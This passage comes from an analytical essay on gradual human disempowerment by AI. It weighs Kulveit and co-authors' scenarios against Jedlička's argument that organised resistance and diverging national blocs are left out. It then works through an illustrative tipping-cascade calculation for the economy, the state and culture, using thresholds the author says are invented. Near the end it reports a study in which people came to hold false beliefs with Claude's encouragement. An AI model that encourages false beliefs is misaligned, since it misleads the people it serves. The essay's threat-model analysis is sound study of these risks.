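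Chin uses the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical comparison, when interacting trading programs helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values. The crash shows that years of gradual automation can end in a sudden failure. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so it is poor evidence about irreversible losses.

### Resistance and rival blocs

In these models, people mostly adapt to AI and rarely organise against it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences similarly argues that the gradual scenarios themselves include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

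Much of that missing feedback comes from how people interpret events. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, expectations about AI can lead people to act long before AI does what they expect. Jedlička calls a social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity that some expect from AI.

Workers have organised against new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Other people would defend AI because their jobs or investments depended on it, so the two groups might come into conflict instead of humans gradually losing influence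 without a fight.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Early choices about technology and law can be hard to undo, as with railway gauges, so these differences may last.

The critique identifies a real gap, but Kulveit and his co-authors say more about resistance than it suggests. They ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and give several reasons for doubt. One is political spending by companies that profit from automation. Another is that governments with AI surveillance may be able to break up protests before they grow. A country that holds back may also fall behind its rivals, leaving the most powerful economies where people have the least influence.

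Kulveit and his co-authors also argue that some remedies shift the problem elsewhere. If a government supports unemployed workers with taxes on AI companies, it solves an economic problem, but citizens then depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. They still think people can intervene, and suggest limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic processes.

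Evidence from past resistance supports both sides. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, though labour movements later in the century won lasting changes. Resistance could also speed up the loss of influence if it gave governments a reason to automate their police.

Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. That is probably true of any detailed story about the future, but an outcome can be more likely than any one story that leads to it, and many different histories, with and without riots, could leave people with little influence. Differences between countries are a stronger reason for doubt, because Kulveit and his co-authors describe a loss that is global and permanent. If one large bloc kept its people in charge and could withstand competition from the others, disempowerment would not be global.

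### Three systems in one equation

The equation from the climate cascade models can show how much these disagreements matter. Delegation to AI replaces warming, and the economy, the state and culture replace ice sheets and currents. Suppose each system stops serving people once AI carries out some share of society's consequential tasks, meaning those that affect what happens to people. The thresholds are invented, and are equally likely to lie anywhere from 40% to 100% for the economy, 50% to 100% for the state and 30% to 100% for culture.

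If people delegate 60% of consequential tasks, the calculation without any coupling is short:

1. The economy's range covers 60 percentage points, and 20 of them lie below 60%. Its chance of having tipped is 20/60, or 1/3.
2. The state's chance is 10/50, or 1/5.
3. Culture's chance is 30/70, or 3/7.
4. The chance that none has tipped is 2/3 × 4/5 × 4/7, or about 30%. The chance that at least one has tipped is therefore about 70%.
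5. The chance that all three have tipped is 1/3 × 1/5 × 3/7, or about 3%.

Now suppose that when one system tips, it halves the thresholds of the other two. The economy's range becomes 20–50%, the state's 25–50% and culture's 15–50%. All of these lie below 60%, so whenever one system tips, the other two tip as well, and the chance that all three tip rises from 3% to 70%.

In the climate equation, the effects of tipped elements are additive. If one tipped element lowers a threshold by a tenth, two lower it by a fifth. The table shows the results for weaker links at the same 60% delegation.

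| Cut in each threshold per tipped system | At least one tips | All three tip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3% |
| 10% | 70% | 15% |
| 25% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |

As in the climate model, the most important question about the links is whether they are negligible or modest. Moving from no link to a 25% cut adds 55 percentage points to the chance of losing all three systems, while doubling the cut to 50% adds only 12 more.

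These figures assume that a system has no effect on the others until it has tipped. In the full equation, a system under pressure starts to shift before it tips, and this slightly affects the others. Suppose the thresholds are 65% for the economy and 80% for both the state and culture. At 60% delegation, no system has reached its threshold, but if the links are strong enough to halve thresholds, all three tip in the full equation. Across all possible thresholds, the chance that at least one system tips rises from 70% to between 83% and 92%. Nobody has evidence on whether institutions influence each other in this way, so the increase comes entirely from the form of the equation.

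Delegation is the easiest input to measure, but the result depends heavily on how one defines it. Suppose AI drafts 90% of consequential decisions, but officials properly review enough of them that only 40% take effect without a real check. Entering 90% gives a 99.5% chance that at least one system tips, while entering 40% gives 14%. Shu and Wei's φ would support using 40%. Whoever sets the thresholds would have to use the same definition, since a threshold based on drafted decisions would not apply to unchecked ones.

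The thresholds are much harder to measure. Researchers could look for them in individual offices or towns that have automated at different speeds, but a national threshold might become visible only after a country had crossed it. Researchers would also have to define what it means for a culture to stop serving people. To measure the links, Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. This would show how companies use AI to influence governments, but not how far that influence lowers the state's threshold.

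The calculation can include resistance as a limit on delegation. If early opposition held delegation at 40% instead of 60%, the chance that at least one system tips would fall from 70% to 14%. With links that halve thresholds, the chance of losing all three would fall to 12%. An early response could therefore matter more than anything else in the example, which supports Jedlička's complaint about leaving resistance out.

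A late response would achieve much less. In the cubic equation, a system that has tipped does not recover even if delegation falls to zero. If culture tipped first and halved the other thresholds, people would have to cut delegation below 20% to be certain of saving the economy and the state. Real institutions may be easier to repair than the equation implies, since a government can rehire officials and reopen decisions, but repair becomes harder once few people know how to do the work.

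How early people respond depends partly on what they can see. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, people who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately because a partner or relative reacted badly. Most people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement kept believing them. Workers who lose their jobs within a year will notice, as the Luddites did, but voters whose representatives come to rely on AI for advice may notice only that public services have improved.
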